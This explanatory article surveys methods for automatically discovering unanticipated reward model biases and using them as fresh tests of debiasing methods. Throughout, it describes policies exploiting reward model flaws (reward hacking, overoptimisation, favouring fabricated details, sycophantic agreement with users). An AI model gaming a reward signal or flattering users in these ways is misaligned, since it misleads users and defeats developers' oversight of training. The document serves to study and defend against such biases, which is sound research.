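# Finding unanticipated reward model biases automatically and using them as fresh test sets

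## Reward model biases and why lists of known ones make a weak test

A reward model is a neural network, usually a language model with an added scoring layer, that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single number estimating how good the response is. Developers use these scores to train other language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common method for turning a text predictor into an assistant, people or AI systems first compare pairs of responses. The reward model learns to predict their choices, and a second model, the policy, then learns to write responses that score highly. A reward model bias is a consistent error in which the score rises with a feature that does not make a response better, such as length or bold type. The policy can then learn to produce more of that feature.

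Researchers have known about several reward model biases for years and have published many methods for removing them, but they mostly test those methods on the biases they already know. More recently, several groups have built tools that search for biases nobody has listed. The biases these tools find could be used to test debiasing methods on biases they weren't designed to remove.

### From preference pairs to an exploitable score

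Each training example consists of a prompt x, a response y⁺ that a rater chose and a response y⁻ that the rater rejected. Most reward models learn from such pairs through the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It gives the probability that a rater prefers y⁺ to y⁻ as

P(y⁺ preferred to y⁻) = σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

where r is the score and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. Training minimises the negative logarithm of that probability, averaged over the pairs:

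loss = −log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

When the two scores are equal, the probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. The loss falls to 0.13 when the chosen response scores two points higher than the other, and rises to 2.13 when it scores two points lower. Each training step therefore raises the chosen response's score relative to the other, with the largest push when the model ranks the pair incorrectly.

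The loss does not account for why a person chose one answer over another. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, cite an estimate that always preferring the longer answer matches 57.1% of the human votes in Chatbot Arena, a large public collection of comparisons between chatbots. On data like that, a reward model can lower its loss by scoring longer answers slightly higher, even on prompts where length adds nothing. They also point out that many scoring functions fit the same comparisons equally well, so more data of the same kind may not determine which features the score depends on.

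Policy training then selects for high scores, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. A score gain from a style that the reward model overrates counts as much as one from a real improvement, and may be easier to reach. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) studied this effect in a synthetic setting where a fixed "gold" reward model stood in for human raters. According to the summary in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), the gold score first rises with the square root of the policy's divergence from the starting model, then declines. Past that peak, responses get worse as the trained reward model's score rises.

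OpenAI found a reward bias that a list of known biases would be very unlikely to include. From GPT-5.1 on, its models began to mention goblins, gremlins and similar creatures in their answers. Mentions of "goblin" rose 175% after that model's launch, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, and the optional "Nerdy" personality accounted for 66.7% of them but only 2.5% of responses. The cause was a reward signal in that personality's training that happened to favour creature metaphors. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from*, the company removed the signal and filtered out training data that contained creature words, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause.

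### A definition that a program can compute

Finding biases automatically requires a definition that does not depend on somebody recognising a bias on sight. The definition that Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) give in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* starts from an attribute, which is a feature of a response that someone can describe in words and check as present or absent, such as "ends with a summary". For an attribute A, they build counterfactual pairs, which are two versions of the same response to the same prompt that differ, as nearly as possible, only in A. A separate language model, the rewriter, makes the versions with minimal edits, though it sometimes changes more than the attribute.

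Two averages over many pairs then decide the matter. The bias strength is the mean difference in reward:

R(A) = average of [ r(x, version with A) − r(x, version without A) ]

The other average comes from an LLM judge, a general language model that compares the two versions and picks the better one. Each pair counts 1 if the judge picks the version with A, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if it picks the version without:

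J(A) = average of the judge's verdicts

An attribute A counts as a bias of the reward model when R(A) > 0 and J(A) < 0.5. The second condition is needed because even under a good reward model, R(A) is positive for many attributes, such as correctness. Wang and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge in place of costly human raters.

Here is a small example, with invented numbers throughout. Let A be "closes with an offer of further help", and take four counterfactual pairs.

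| Pair | Reward with A | Reward without A | Difference | Judge picks | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1 | 2.4 | +0.7 | without A | 0 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 2.0 | −0.2 | tie | 0.5 |
| 3 | 4.0 | 2.9 | +1.1 | without A | 0 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.2 | +0.4 | with A | 1 |

The differences average to R(A) = 2.0/4 = 0.5 and the verdicts to J(A) = 1.5/4 = 0.375, so the closing offer is a bias, even though it lowered the reward in pair 2 and the judge favored it in pair 4. For a Bradley–Terry model, a lead of 0.5 points means a predicted preference of σ(0.5), or about 62%. If the judge had reversed its verdict on pair 1, J(A) would be 0.625 and there would be no bias. A real audit needs far more than four pairs, along with a test of statistical significance.

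Measured values can be much larger than 0.5. Wang and colleagues tested Skywork-V2-8B, an open reward model then leading the RewardBench 2 leaderboard, on questions about events that never happened. Adding specific invented details to the answer raised the reward by 2.52 points on average, though the judge preferred those versions only 15.6% of the time. A 2.52-point lead corresponds to a predicted preference of about 93% for the fabricated version.

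Both averages also depend on the choice of prompts. On a broad mixture of prompts, the same reward model favoured only bold type out of seven formatting features. On requests for how-to guides, it strongly favoured lists as well. A reward model can therefore be biased on some kinds of prompt and not others, and a test for the relevant attribute will miss the bias if it uses the wrong prompts. Wang and colleagues also caution that some biases may do no damage, because a policy may never write the kind of text that the reward model misjudges.

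### Debiasing, and the tests it usually faces

A debiasing method changes a reward model's data, training or scoring so that the score depends less on a bias. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) changes the data by reweighting preference pairs according to each pair's measured effect on benchmark losses. *RewardExplainer* (2026) adds a superficial feature to rejected responses and trains the reward model to keep ranking them below the chosen ones. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) changes the training itself. Other methods correct a trained model while it scores, without retraining it. The crudest subtracts a fixed amount per character of length. *SteerRM* (2026) uses a more refined method that suppresses internal features that respond to style.

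The tests are much less varied than the methods. The reweighting method gains 14.2 percentage points, and *SteerRM* 7.3 points on average, on the Hard split of RM-Bench, where the worse answer has the more stylish formatting. *SteerRM* also tests one controlled bias unrelated to formatting. The information-theoretic method brings the win rates of bold and list versions from 89.0% and 92.5% close to the ideal 50%. *BiasReducer* (2026) tests a wider range of biases (length, authority, beauty, assertiveness, sycophancy, sentiment and concreteness), but these categories were also chosen beforehand. In the reweighting study, as Lamparth and colleagues observe, the same benchmark both defines the target of the intervention and scores the result.

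Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, show how closely a method can be matched to its test. They name five biases: length, number of paragraph breaks, overlap in wording with the prompt, exclamation marks and bold text. Using 500 examples from the benchmark RewardBench, they correlate each neuron's activation with each of the five quantities and select the neurons with the most positive and most negative correlations. They hold those neurons at their median values when the reward model scores a response, to estimate what the score would be if the two responses being compared were equal in these respects. This changes less than 2% of the neurons.

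The test set is the rest of RewardBench, divided into "biased" and "unbiased" subsets for each of the same five features. For length, the preferred response is the longer one in the biased subset and the shorter one in the unbiased subset. A reward model that gives higher scores to longer responses does well on the first and badly on the second. FsfairX, one of the two reward models given the intervention, scores 95.14% on the biased subset and 77.93% on the unbiased one. The intervention raises the unbiased score to 78.02%. A plain length penalty raises it to 85.12% but lowers the biased score to 93.45%. For paragraph breaks, the intervention lowers accuracy on the unbiased subset from 75.63% to 74.91%. For bold text, every model and method scores either 100% or 66.67% on the unbiased subset, which suggests that it contains only a handful of pairs.

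These effects are small, but the design matters more here than their size. Shinoda and colleagues use the same five features to decide which neurons to edit, how many to edit, and how to divide the test data. A sixth bias could show up only indirectly, as a change in overall accuracy or in the separate benchmarks for style and for the trained policies. They say in their limitations section that it is unclear how well the method generalises to biases beyond the five. In an appendix, they suggest that it also reduces needless lists, which it never targeted, but the evidence is sample responses to a single question, and lists are similar to paragraph breaks and bold type.

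### One bias after another

Known biases are still worth testing, because they have not gone away. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested four recent, highly ranked reward models and an older one built on the DeBERTa network. To measure length bias, they wrote three answers to each of a set of grade-school maths problems: a concise correct one, an incorrect one of similar length, and a padded correct one nearly three times as long. Padding should not change how often a reward model ranks the correct answer above the incorrect one. Yet padding the correct answer raised the DeBERTa model's accuracy from 49.5%, no better than chance, to 83.7%. It lowered the newer models' accuracy, and one from the Allen Institute fell from 81.2% to 56.2%. Developers had curated the newer models' training data to counter long-windedness, and apparently overcorrected.

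Overconfidence also persists. When the team put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" in front of a correct answer, accuracy fell by 22.6 points on average. To test for sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user, they kept only questions that the reward model got right unaided and then added a wrong suggestion from the user. The best model favored the wrong suggestion in 23.7% of cases, and the worst did so in 63.3%.

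They also found two biases missing from the usual lists for reward models. First, when a prompt offers several options, accuracy depends on the position of the correct one. The DeBERTa model favours the last option, and the other four favour the first. Second, rewards correlate with the style of particular language models. The team measured how much more probable each response was under one language model than under a panel of others, and correlated that with the reward. The correlations are weak, averaging around 0.1 in absolute value, but for every reward model they reach 0.2 to 0.4 with some language models.

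Their remedy is a linear correction inside the reward model. They average the internal activations over examples that show a bias, subtract the average over examples that do not, and scale the result to unit length to get a direction p. Before the model computes its score, they remove the part of each new activation h that lies along p, leaving h − (p·h)p. This works well for length and expressed uncertainty. The Allen Institute model's accuracy on padded correct answers recovers from 56.2% to 75.5%, and the average penalty for uncertainty drops from 22.6 points to roughly zero. The correction reduces answer-order bias in some models but barely changes it in others. With the corrections combined, average accuracy on RewardBench 2 falls only from 70.1% to 69.3%.

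The correction did not fix sycophancy. On the maths questions, it cut the Allen Institute model's agreement with users who were right from 96.3% to 27.6% and raised its agreement with users who were wrong from 75.6% to 88.7%. The direction that encodes agreement with the user seems to encode something useful as well. Fein and colleagues argue that no single direction could correct for model style, because the style signal is mixed with content.

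Even where the correction works, it needs examples with and without the bias, so researchers can't use it on a bias they haven't thought of. The two new biases also came from informed guesses, and the list of known biases grows only as fast as researchers come up with such guesses. Answer-order effects were already well documented in chat models, and earlier work had noticed that reward models rank text from their own model family slightly higher.

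Removing a known bias can also bring out another. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small policy against a Skywork reward model and added a length penalty. At the strongest setting, responses shrank from 204 to 170 tokens and accuracy on multiple-choice questions held steady. But the policy's expressed confidence in its answers rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on open trivia questions fell from 0.56 to 0.41. The penalty would have passed a test for length bias alone. These results come from one policy and one reward model, with four runs per setting, and the trivia result has a wide margin of error. Lamparth and colleagues also surveyed 30 published debiasing works, and none reported enough to rule out a shift of this kind. Only three tracked any feature of the policy's outputs besides the intended one, and those features were length and refusals.

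They also prove that no score computed on a fixed set of test responses can distinguish a bias that is gone from one that has moved, even with access to the true reward. This holds for new test pairs as well as old ones, so a better test set cannot replace measurements on text from the trained policy. But those measurements also need a list of features to check, and they cover only the features on it.

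There are three ways to find unknown biases so that a test can include them. One has a language model read responses alongside their rewards, propose in plain words what the reward model might be overrating, and check each proposal on counterfactual pairs. Another splits the preference data or the reward model's activations into measurable features and identifies which ones drive the score. The third, adversarial search, optimises directly for bad responses that score high.

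## The view that a language model can propose the biases in plain words

This approach is appealing largely because the search produces short descriptions, such as "ends with the exact phrase 'Hope this helps!'", one of the candidate biases that Wang and colleagues found for Skywork-V2-8B. Anyone can read that description and decide whether the phrase makes an answer better. A rewriter can add the phrase to thousands of answers on subjects that the search did not cover, and each edit yields a counterfactual pair. The pairs are ordinary text, so they can test any reward model, including a debiased version of the one under study.

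Other kinds of output are harder to reuse. A single bad response with a high score doesn't show which of its features earned the score, and a direction in one network's activations has no meaning in another network. A search in words also needs only the reward model's scores on prompts and responses, so an outside auditor could run it without the weights or the training data. Wang and colleagues expect that using more capable language models will by itself improve the results.

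The main doubt is whether the proposals are new. A large language model's training data includes a good deal about length bias and sycophancy, so the model can simply repeat these known biases when someone asks what a reward model might overrate. A test set made from such answers would add little new. Some research groups take care to prevent this, while others give the model known biases as a starting point.

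The technique predates its use on reward models. Zhong and colleagues (2024) had language models propose and refine descriptions of patterns in large collections of text. *VibeCheck* (Dunlap and colleagues, 2024) described differences in style between chatbots.

### From scored answers to candidate biases

Wang and colleagues (ICML 2026) begin with 20 handwritten topics, including Python debugging, workplace emails, requests to affirm a conspiracy theory and questions about events that never happened. For each topic, one language model invents concrete situations and another writes several user prompts for each. The topics are narrow because a reward model's preferences can change with the kind of prompt, as they did for lists in how-to guides. But the search will miss a bias that appears only on subjects outside the handwritten list.

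Six open language models, with between 1 billion and 72 billion parameters, then answer the prompts, and the reward model scores the answers. Another language model receives several answers to the same prompt in order of score and names features that distinguish the high-scoring answers from the low-scoring ones. Its instructions do not mention reward models or bias, because Wang and colleagues did not want it to propose biases it had read about. They also reverse the scores by subtracting each one from the highest in its group, so that the answer with the highest reward shows the lowest number. They then ask which features are more common among the low scorers, so the language model looks for faults in the answers that the reward model preferred.

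This produces roughly 250 proposals per topic. A language model groups the ones that mean the same thing and keeps one from each group, which leaves 64. The search then runs five rounds, each with the same steps:

1. A rewriter adds each candidate attribute to a sample of answers, and the reward model's scores give R(A). Up to 40% of the candidates drop out here, those with the lowest values.
2. The LLM judge compares the two versions for the remaining candidates, which gives J(A). Up to 30% drop out, those with the highest values.
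3. Of the rest, the search keeps the 16 candidates closest to the Pareto frontier, or 10 in the last round.
4. A language model sees each survivor with its history and writes four variations on it. Survivors and variations enter the next round together.

A candidate is on the Pareto frontier if no other candidate has both a higher R(A) and a lower J(A). For example, suppose there are four candidates, W (R = 0.9, J = 0.45), X (R = 0.5, J = 0.20), Y (R = 0.4, J = 0.30) and Z (R = −0.4, J = 0.06). Y is not on the frontier, because X has a higher R(A) and a lower J(A). The other three are. Z is included even though its attribute lowers the reward, because it has the lowest J(A).

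The search tries 320 candidates per topic, made up of 64 starting candidates and four sets of 64 variations. The ten finalists are then checked using new prompts, two additional rewriters, a statistical test and a human reading, and typically zero to five of them remain.

### What the search found in one reward model

For Skywork-V2-8B, Wang and colleagues were left with 17 candidates from 7 of the 20 topics. They measured all 17 on test prompts not used in the search. For ten of them, adding the attribute significantly raised the reward, but the judge significantly preferred the version without it. The other 13 topics, including medical advice, school maths and emotional support, produced no candidates that reached this test.

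Some of the 17 biases are close to ones researchers had already listed. Telling a believer in a conspiracy theory that vigilance shows responsible scepticism is a form of sycophancy, and quoting an official without a source is an appeal to authority. Others, which hardly anyone would think to list, include a "What would change my view" sentence in answers about politics, a silent version of every idea for a TikTok video, and a note on the mistakes that usually get people caught in answers to people who want help with a misdeed.

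The strangest candidate is three spaces between words, in answers to questions about the assistant's political opinions. Wang and colleagues traced it back to a typo in one of the sampled answers:

| Round | Attribute | R(A) | J(A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Minor spelling or typographical errors | −0.40 | 0.06 |
| 1 | Repeated or doubled words | −0.76 | 0.00 |
| 2 | Wider gaps between the words | +0.91 | 0.22 |
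| 3 | Three spaces in each gap | +0.41 | 0.03 |

The reward model correctly penalised typos and doubled words, so a search that kept only attributes with a positive R(A) would have dropped this line of candidates at the start. It survived because the judge almost never preferred the faulty version, and a very low J(A) is enough to keep a candidate near the frontier. Two variations later, the search reached triple spaces, a fault that the reward model favoured. When Wang and colleagues tested it on their other topics, they saw the same preference for most conversational prompts that call for plain text, though not for all.

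This find depended on luck, since another sample of answers might not have contained a typo. The language model probably came up with five of the 17 candidates, including triple spaces, by varying earlier proposals rather than by reading the samples, since those five appear in 0.0% of the sampled answers.

A second case shows how the wording of a proposal can mislead. On questions about events that never happened, the search proposed "a brief quotation attributed to a named official or agency". In one pair, the original answer said only that it couldn't provide information about a newspaper's corrections, and the rewriter added a denial from an invented editor-in-chief. Wang and colleagues suspected a broader bias. Before seeing the test results, they described it themselves as specific, false but not obviously wrong details about the event. This handwritten description produced the reward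 gain of 2.52 ± 0.51 points mentioned earlier. The search had found a related feature, but people had to identify the broader bias. Test pairs built from the original wording would have covered only fake quotations, so a debiasing method could have passed them while the reward model still favoured other invented details.

The printed examples also suggest that some of the biases found could simply reflect low scores for bare refusals. In several topics, the original answer is a one-sentence refusal, and the edit adds a sentence to it. A reward model that scores bare refusals low might give a higher score after almost any addition.

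### Several rounds against one

The history of the triple spaces suggests that repeated variation helps, but it is a single case. Wang and colleagues therefore compared three searches that each used 320 candidates: five rounds with four variations per survivor, three rounds with eight, and a flat search with one round. In the flat search, a language model writes four variations on each of 64 starting attributes before any attribute has a score, so any advantage of the multi-round searches should come from using scores to guide the variations.

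To compare the results, they needed a number that goes up with strong biases but does not count one bias several times under different wordings. Their diversity-adjusted bias strength (DABS) leaves out every attribute with a J(A) above a chosen threshold and sorts the rest from the highest R(A) to the lowest. A text embedding model turns each description into a vector e of length 1, in such a way that descriptions with similar meanings get similar vectors. Then

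DABS = Σᵢ R(Aᵢ) · (1 − max over j < i of ⟨eᵢ, eⱼ⟩)

The inner product ⟨eᵢ, eⱼ⟩ is 1 for identical vectors and close to 0 for unrelated ones, so an attribute adds little if it means nearly the same as a stronger one. Suppose three attributes have reward gains of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.5. The first adds its full 2.0. If the second has a similarity of 0.9 to the first, it adds only 1.0 × 0.1 = 0.1. If the third's highest similarity to the other two is 0.2, it adds 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. The total is 2.5, compared with 3.5 for a plain sum.

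The five-round search did best on this measure, followed by the three-round search and then the flat one. The order was roughly the same across the six topics that yielded any confirmed attributes. But each configuration ran only once because of cost, and Wang and colleagues say firm conclusions would need more runs. One lucky sample, like the answer with the typo, could shift the result for a whole topic.

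### Biases drawn out of a judge's mistakes

*BIASSCOPE* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) looks for biases in LLM judges instead of reward models. Its method uses the judge's ability to explain its verdict, which a reward model lacks.

The search starts with a library of seven known biases, such as a preference for longer answers, and a set of prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. For each worse answer, a strong language model, the teacher, picks a bias from the library at random and rewrites the answer to show that bias while keeping its substance. The judge then compares the two answers and gives reasons. Whenever it picks the worse one, the program prompts it to explain its mistaken reasoning further. Lai and colleagues call this error cascading. They expect a model that justifies a mistake to make more mistakes, which expose more of what misled it.

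The teacher reads these explanations with the answers and names the bias behind each mistake. It compares the new biases with one another and with the library, and merges those that overlap. New biases join the library if they raise the judge's error rate on JudgeBench, a separate benchmark with objectively correct answers. The next round draws from the larger library, so a bias found in one round can cause new mistakes in the next. Lai and colleagues stop after four rounds, by which time most judges yield few new biases.

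They ran this on seven small open models because closed ones would have cost too much, and they used Qwen2.5-72B as the teacher. The last column of the table gives the average rise in the judge's error rate on JudgeBench when the worse answers show one of the biases they found.

| Judge | Error rate before | Biases found | Rise in error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 48.6% | 48 | 4.5 |
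| Mistral-7B | 43.9% | 41 | 7.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 41.7% | 29 | 10.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 43.4% | 27 | 4.7 |
| InternLM3-8B | 45.3% | 19 | 5.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 37.7% | 19 | 10.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 36.9% | 14 | 5.8 |

The seven judges' error rates rose by 6.9 points on average. This average was bound to be positive, because it covers only biases that had already raised the error rate on the same benchmark. The rise was largest in maths, where the judges had originally made the fewest mistakes, at 11.1 points.

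Lai and colleagues conclude from the counts that stronger judges have fewer biases. That may be true, but the judge with 48 biases was wrong 48.6% of the time on the unaltered answers. Guessing would give 50%, so it is hard to say that this judge has preferences. The counts also depend as much on the search as on the judge. For Llama-3.1-8B, the search found 29 biases with the usual teacher, 19 with GPT-OSS-120B and 9 with the smaller GPT-OSS-20B. In a separate single-round test, using all of a dataset instead of a quarter of it raised the count for Mistral-7B from 12 to 27.

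Lai and colleagues give as examples "novelty bias", which is overvaluing new or unusual information, and "exact match bias", which is preferring answers that repeat the wording of a source. Both sound like terms from a textbook on human cognitive biases. A teacher model that has to name a mistake may well reuse existing names, and nothing in the procedure discourages this.

An ordinary reward model outputs only a number, so the loop would need changes before it could work on one. Removing the extra round of explanation lowers the count only slightly, from 27 to 25 for Qwen2.5-7B and from 48 to 43 for Qwen2.5-1.5B. But that comparison kept the judge's first explanation, which a reward model can't provide either.

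### Training a model to explain the scores

*RewardExplainer* describes how to train a small language model, the explainer, to explain the scores of a reward model that gives no explanations itself. The explainer reads a prompt with two answers and states why one answer scored higher. A typical statement is "directly answers the question before providing additional context".

Training has two stages. In the first, GPT-4o writes explanations for 4,825 pairs of answers, and the explainer learns to imitate them. At this point its explanations are plausible, but nobody has checked them against the reward model. The second stage does so on 4,000 pairs. The explainer writes several sets of explanations for each pair, and another language model edits the answers to test every explanation m in both directions:

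- adding m to the lower-scoring answer should raise its reward;
- removing m from the higher-scoring answer should lower its reward.

One pair of answers responds to the question "Why are waves always on land?". The proposed explanation for their difference in reward is that the higher-scoring answer includes an invitation to specify the type of wave. Adding such an invitation to the other answer raised its reward from −4.156 to −1.688. Removing the invitation from the higher-scoring answer lowered its reward from 4.625 to 4.312, so the explanation passed both tests.

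For each pair, the explanations that pass both tests form a set M⁺, and an equal number that fail at least one form a set M⁻. The explainer then trains on these sets with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that learns from preferences without a separate reward model:

loss = −log σ( β · [ log( π(M⁺ | x) / π₀(M⁺ | x) ) − log( π(M⁻ | x) / π₀(M⁻ | x) ) ] )

Here x is the prompt with its two answers, π is the probability the explainer now gives to a set of explanations, π₀ is the probability it gave before this stage, and β is a constant set to 0.1. The formula is the Bradley–Terry loss with a change in log-probability in place of the reward. The loss falls as the explainer makes the confirmed explanations more likely relative to the failed ones.

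The team then tested the explainer on 300 new pairs per reward model, with three explanations for each pair. The table shows the percentage of explanations that passed for the version of the explainer built on Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model.

| Reward model | Source of the explanations | Adding raises reward | Removing lowers reward | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | GPT-4o | 45.6 | 43.5 | 35.6 |
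| FsfairX | Explainer before DPO | 45.0 | 42.5 | 32.3 |
| FsfairX | Explainer after DPO | 65.3 | 58.6 | 48.4 |
| Skywork-V2-1.7B | GPT-4o | 49.8 | 44.3 | 35.0 |
| Skywork-V2-1.7B | Explainer before DPO | 39.8 | 35.0 | 27.1 |
| Skywork-V2-1.7B | Explainer after DPO | 59.4 | 51.7 | 41.4 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | GPT-4o | 48.8 | 46.9 | 38.1 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | Explainer before DPO | 48.5 | 46.5 | 38.0 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | Explainer after DPO | 55.8 | 53.3 | 42.9 |

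After the second stage, the small explainer does better than GPT-4o, the model it first learned from, on all three reward models. The RM-Mistral-7B result held when the team repeated the training with two other random seeds. An older method that picks from a fixed list of attributes passes both tests only 19% to 23% of the time.

Even so, more than half of the explanations fail at least one test. An edit that moved the reward up or down at random would pass each test half the time, and both about a quarter of the time. GPT-4o does no better than chance on each test taken separately. The comparison is rough, because an explanation that the editing model can't apply may also count as a failure. But it is a reason to check a language model's explanation of a score before trusting it, even when the explanation sounds sensible.

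An explanation can also be correct without describing a bias. One low-scoring answer to the question of why cattle can fly rambled about herbivores and at one point said that cattle have wings. Adding "No—cattle cannot fly" to the start raised its reward from 0.297 to 3.031, and most people would agree that this improved the answer. To separate biases from good judgement, the team keeps only explanations from pairs on which the reward model disagreed with human raters. Wang and colleagues use an LLM judge for this instead of human preferences.

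This method found six biases in RM-Mistral-7B from 50 pairs: padding, polished and technical-sounding language, restating the user's own details, broadening the scope beyond the question, assertive wording, and precise-looking statements of uncertainty. The explainer can write anything, and the team presents its explanations as free of predefined attributes. But about a fifth of the training examples come from two datasets of known reward-hacking patterns, and the prompt that asks for explanations mentions unnecessary length, redundancy, formatting, prestige language, confidence and validation as possible shortcuts. Padding, prestige language and assertive wording therefore appear in both the prompt and the results. The broadened scope and the statements of uncertainty are more plausibly discoveries.

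### Writing out the whole rubric

The methods so far look for one attribute at a time. Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, instead try to write out everything a reward model values and then look for biases in the result. Their method, developed at OpenAI, trains a language model to write rubrics, which are lists of grading criteria in ordinary language. An LLM judge grades pairs of answers by each rubric, and reinforcement learning favours the rubrics that best reproduce the reward model's preferences. The aim is to find the rubric that minimises

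average of KL( P_RM(y₁ preferred to y₂), P_judge(y₁ preferred to y₂, given the rubric) )

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. If the reward model gives y₁ a 90% chance of being the better answer and the judge gives it 60%, the divergence is about 0.23. If the judge gives it 85% instead, the divergence is about 0.01.

The team applied this to two reward models, one trained on the preferences of people similar to ordinary ChatGPT users and the other on those of experts who know OpenAI's policies. The rubric for the ordinary users' model favours accepting the user's premise and a confident tone. It also strongly rewards concrete products such as code or lists, even if they contain "minor inaccuracies". The rubric for the experts' model penalises menus of options and invented details, and favours refusals under 60 words. A third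 reward model, trained on judgements of how web pages look, gave a higher score to a page with a better layout even though its buttons did not work.

On pairs from outside the training data, the rubrics for the ordinary users' model agree with it about 76% of the time. That leaves roughly one pair in four unexplained, and an unusual bias could easily be among them. Rubrics are scored on ordinary answers, which almost never have three spaces between words, so a criterion about spacing would not improve agreement and training would be unlikely to produce it. A matching rubric also doesn't prove that the reward model responds to the criteria as written. An apparent preference for confident answers could really be a preference for something that tends to accompany confidence. Agreement on existing answers can't distinguish these possibilities, though counterfactual pairs could.

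### What each approach needs and yields

| Approach | Needs | Yields | Role of known biases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds of proposals and variations | Rewards, handwritten topics, many calls to an LLM judge | Up to about five descriptions per topic, with test pairs | Instructions hide the purpose of the search |
| Provoked mistakes | A judge that explains itself, answers of known quality, a strong teacher | 14 to 48 named biases per judge | The library starts with seven |
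| Trained explainer | Rewards, thousands of edited answers, new training for each reward model | Explanations for any pair of answers, of which fewer than half pass both tests | The prompt and some of the training data contain them |
| Learned rubric | Rewards and a reinforcement learning run | A description of the reward model's preferences as a whole | The model may choose any criteria |

The search by Wang and colleagues has the clearest advantages for building a fresh test set. It takes steps to avoid repeating known biases, and it measures every proposal on counterfactual pairs, which is the form a test needs. However, it found few biases, and they ran it only on the Skywork-V2 family. The explainer is better suited to commenting on large numbers of answer pairs, which takes little compute once it is trained. Training takes about three and a half hours on one graphics processor, not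 counting the edits. The rubrics give a developer an overview of what a reward model teaches but reveal little about rare errors.

Wang and colleagues also point out that their search works with any two models in place of the reward model and the judge. It finds attributes that the first model favours and the second does not. Researchers could therefore use a debiased reward model as the first and the original as the second to look for preferences that the debiasing introduced, such as the rise in expressed confidence that Lamparth and colleagues saw after a length penalty.

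A list of biases from any of these methods applies to one version of one reward model. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) looks for biases while the policy trains and adds penalties for exploits as they appear. The paper also uses the policy's outputs from such a run to train a new reward model, then trains a policy against that model. Scores on a separate benchmark again rose and then fell while the reward kept climbing, and most of the exploits differed from the earlier ones.

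## The view that biases should be measured as features of the data or the model

Some researchers prefer to start from measurable features because a language model's explanation of a reward can be plausible but wrong. A program can check whether each answer in a dataset contains more than three bullet points, and anyone who reruns it gets the same count. Over tens of thousands of answers, such counts can reveal tendencies too weak to notice by reading ten. Developers can also use these checks to find the examples from which a model learns a bias, then relabel or remove them.

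Measuring biases inside the reward model has a similar appeal. The model computes its score from its activations, so if researchers can split those activations into parts with recognisable meanings, they can calculate how much each part added to the score. They don't have to guess the bias first, so in principle they should find an unfamiliar one as easily as length bias.

A count over preference data can show that chosen answers have a feature more often than rejected ones. It doesn't show that a reward model trained on the data depends on the feature, meaning that the model's score changes when only the feature changes. The model may not learn the correlation, and it can have preferences that the data doesn't contain, such as ones from earlier training. A debiasing method is supposed to reduce the model's dependence on the feature, so a test of the method has to measure that dependence.

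### Patterns written as code

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) measures the correlation first and then the dependence. Ravuru and Srivastava built their procedure for text classifiers and tested it mainly on natural language inference, where a model decides whether one sentence, the premise, implies another, the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. People who write contradictions for training data often just add a "not" or a "never", so a classifier can do fairly well by looking for those words.

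The procedure has six steps:

1. GPT-4o reads 5,000 training examples in batches of 40, without their labels. It proposes surface patterns that recur but shouldn't matter for the task, and writes each one as a line of Python that returns true or false.
2. A second language model, Qwen3-32B, checks that the code does what its description says, and GPT-4o rewrites faulty code. After the program merges duplicates, 172 of the original 625 patterns remain.
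3. The program runs every pattern on every example and tests whether it occurs unusually often with one of the labels. It uses 70% of the examples for this and repeats the test for the successful patterns on the other 30%.
4. It ranks the patterns that pass both times by strength, frequency and precision, and keeps ten.
5. It looks at examples that contain a pattern but have a different label from the usual one, and checks whether the classifier still predicts the usual label too often.
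6. GPT-4o edits examples to remove the pattern while keeping the correct label. The code confirms that the pattern is gone, and Qwen3-32B works out the label without seeing the original one. If the classifier's probability for the usual label falls by more than 3 percentage points on average, and the fall is statistically significant, the classifier depends on the pattern.

One of the ten patterns is a negation word in the hypothesis. The proportions that Ravuru and Srivastava report for the 1,500 held-out examples correspond to these counts:

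| | Contradiction | Other label |
|---|---|---|
| Negation word in the hypothesis | 158 | 139 |
| No negation word | 342 | 861 |

The odds of a contradiction are 158/139, or 1.14, with a negation word and 342/861, or 0.40, without one. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of 2.86. A ratio of 1 would mean that negation words and contradictions were unrelated.

Fisher's exact test then gives the probability of a table at least this uneven if negation words fell on the examples at random and the row and column totals stayed the same. Here it is below 0.001. But 172 patterns and three labels make 516 tests, and at the usual 5% threshold about 26 of them would succeed by chance. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure corrects for this. It sorts the m probabilities from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which

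p₍ₖ₎ ≤ 0.05 · k/m

and accepts the first k results. This keeps the expected share of false discoveries among the accepted results to 5%. The cutoff in this study came to about 0.004. The whole run, including the edits, cost less than ten dollars in fees for the language models.

### When a classifier ignores a correlation

Ravuru and Srivastava applied the ten patterns to two older language models, BERT and RoBERTa, which they had trained on the same data. In all three training runs, BERT depended on nine of the patterns and RoBERTa on six. Removing negation words lowered the predicted probability of a contradiction by 7.9 points on average. Removing words that the two sentences shared lowered the probability of an implication by up to 15 points. Earlier researchers had documented both shortcuts, so these results confirm that the procedure can find real shortcuts.

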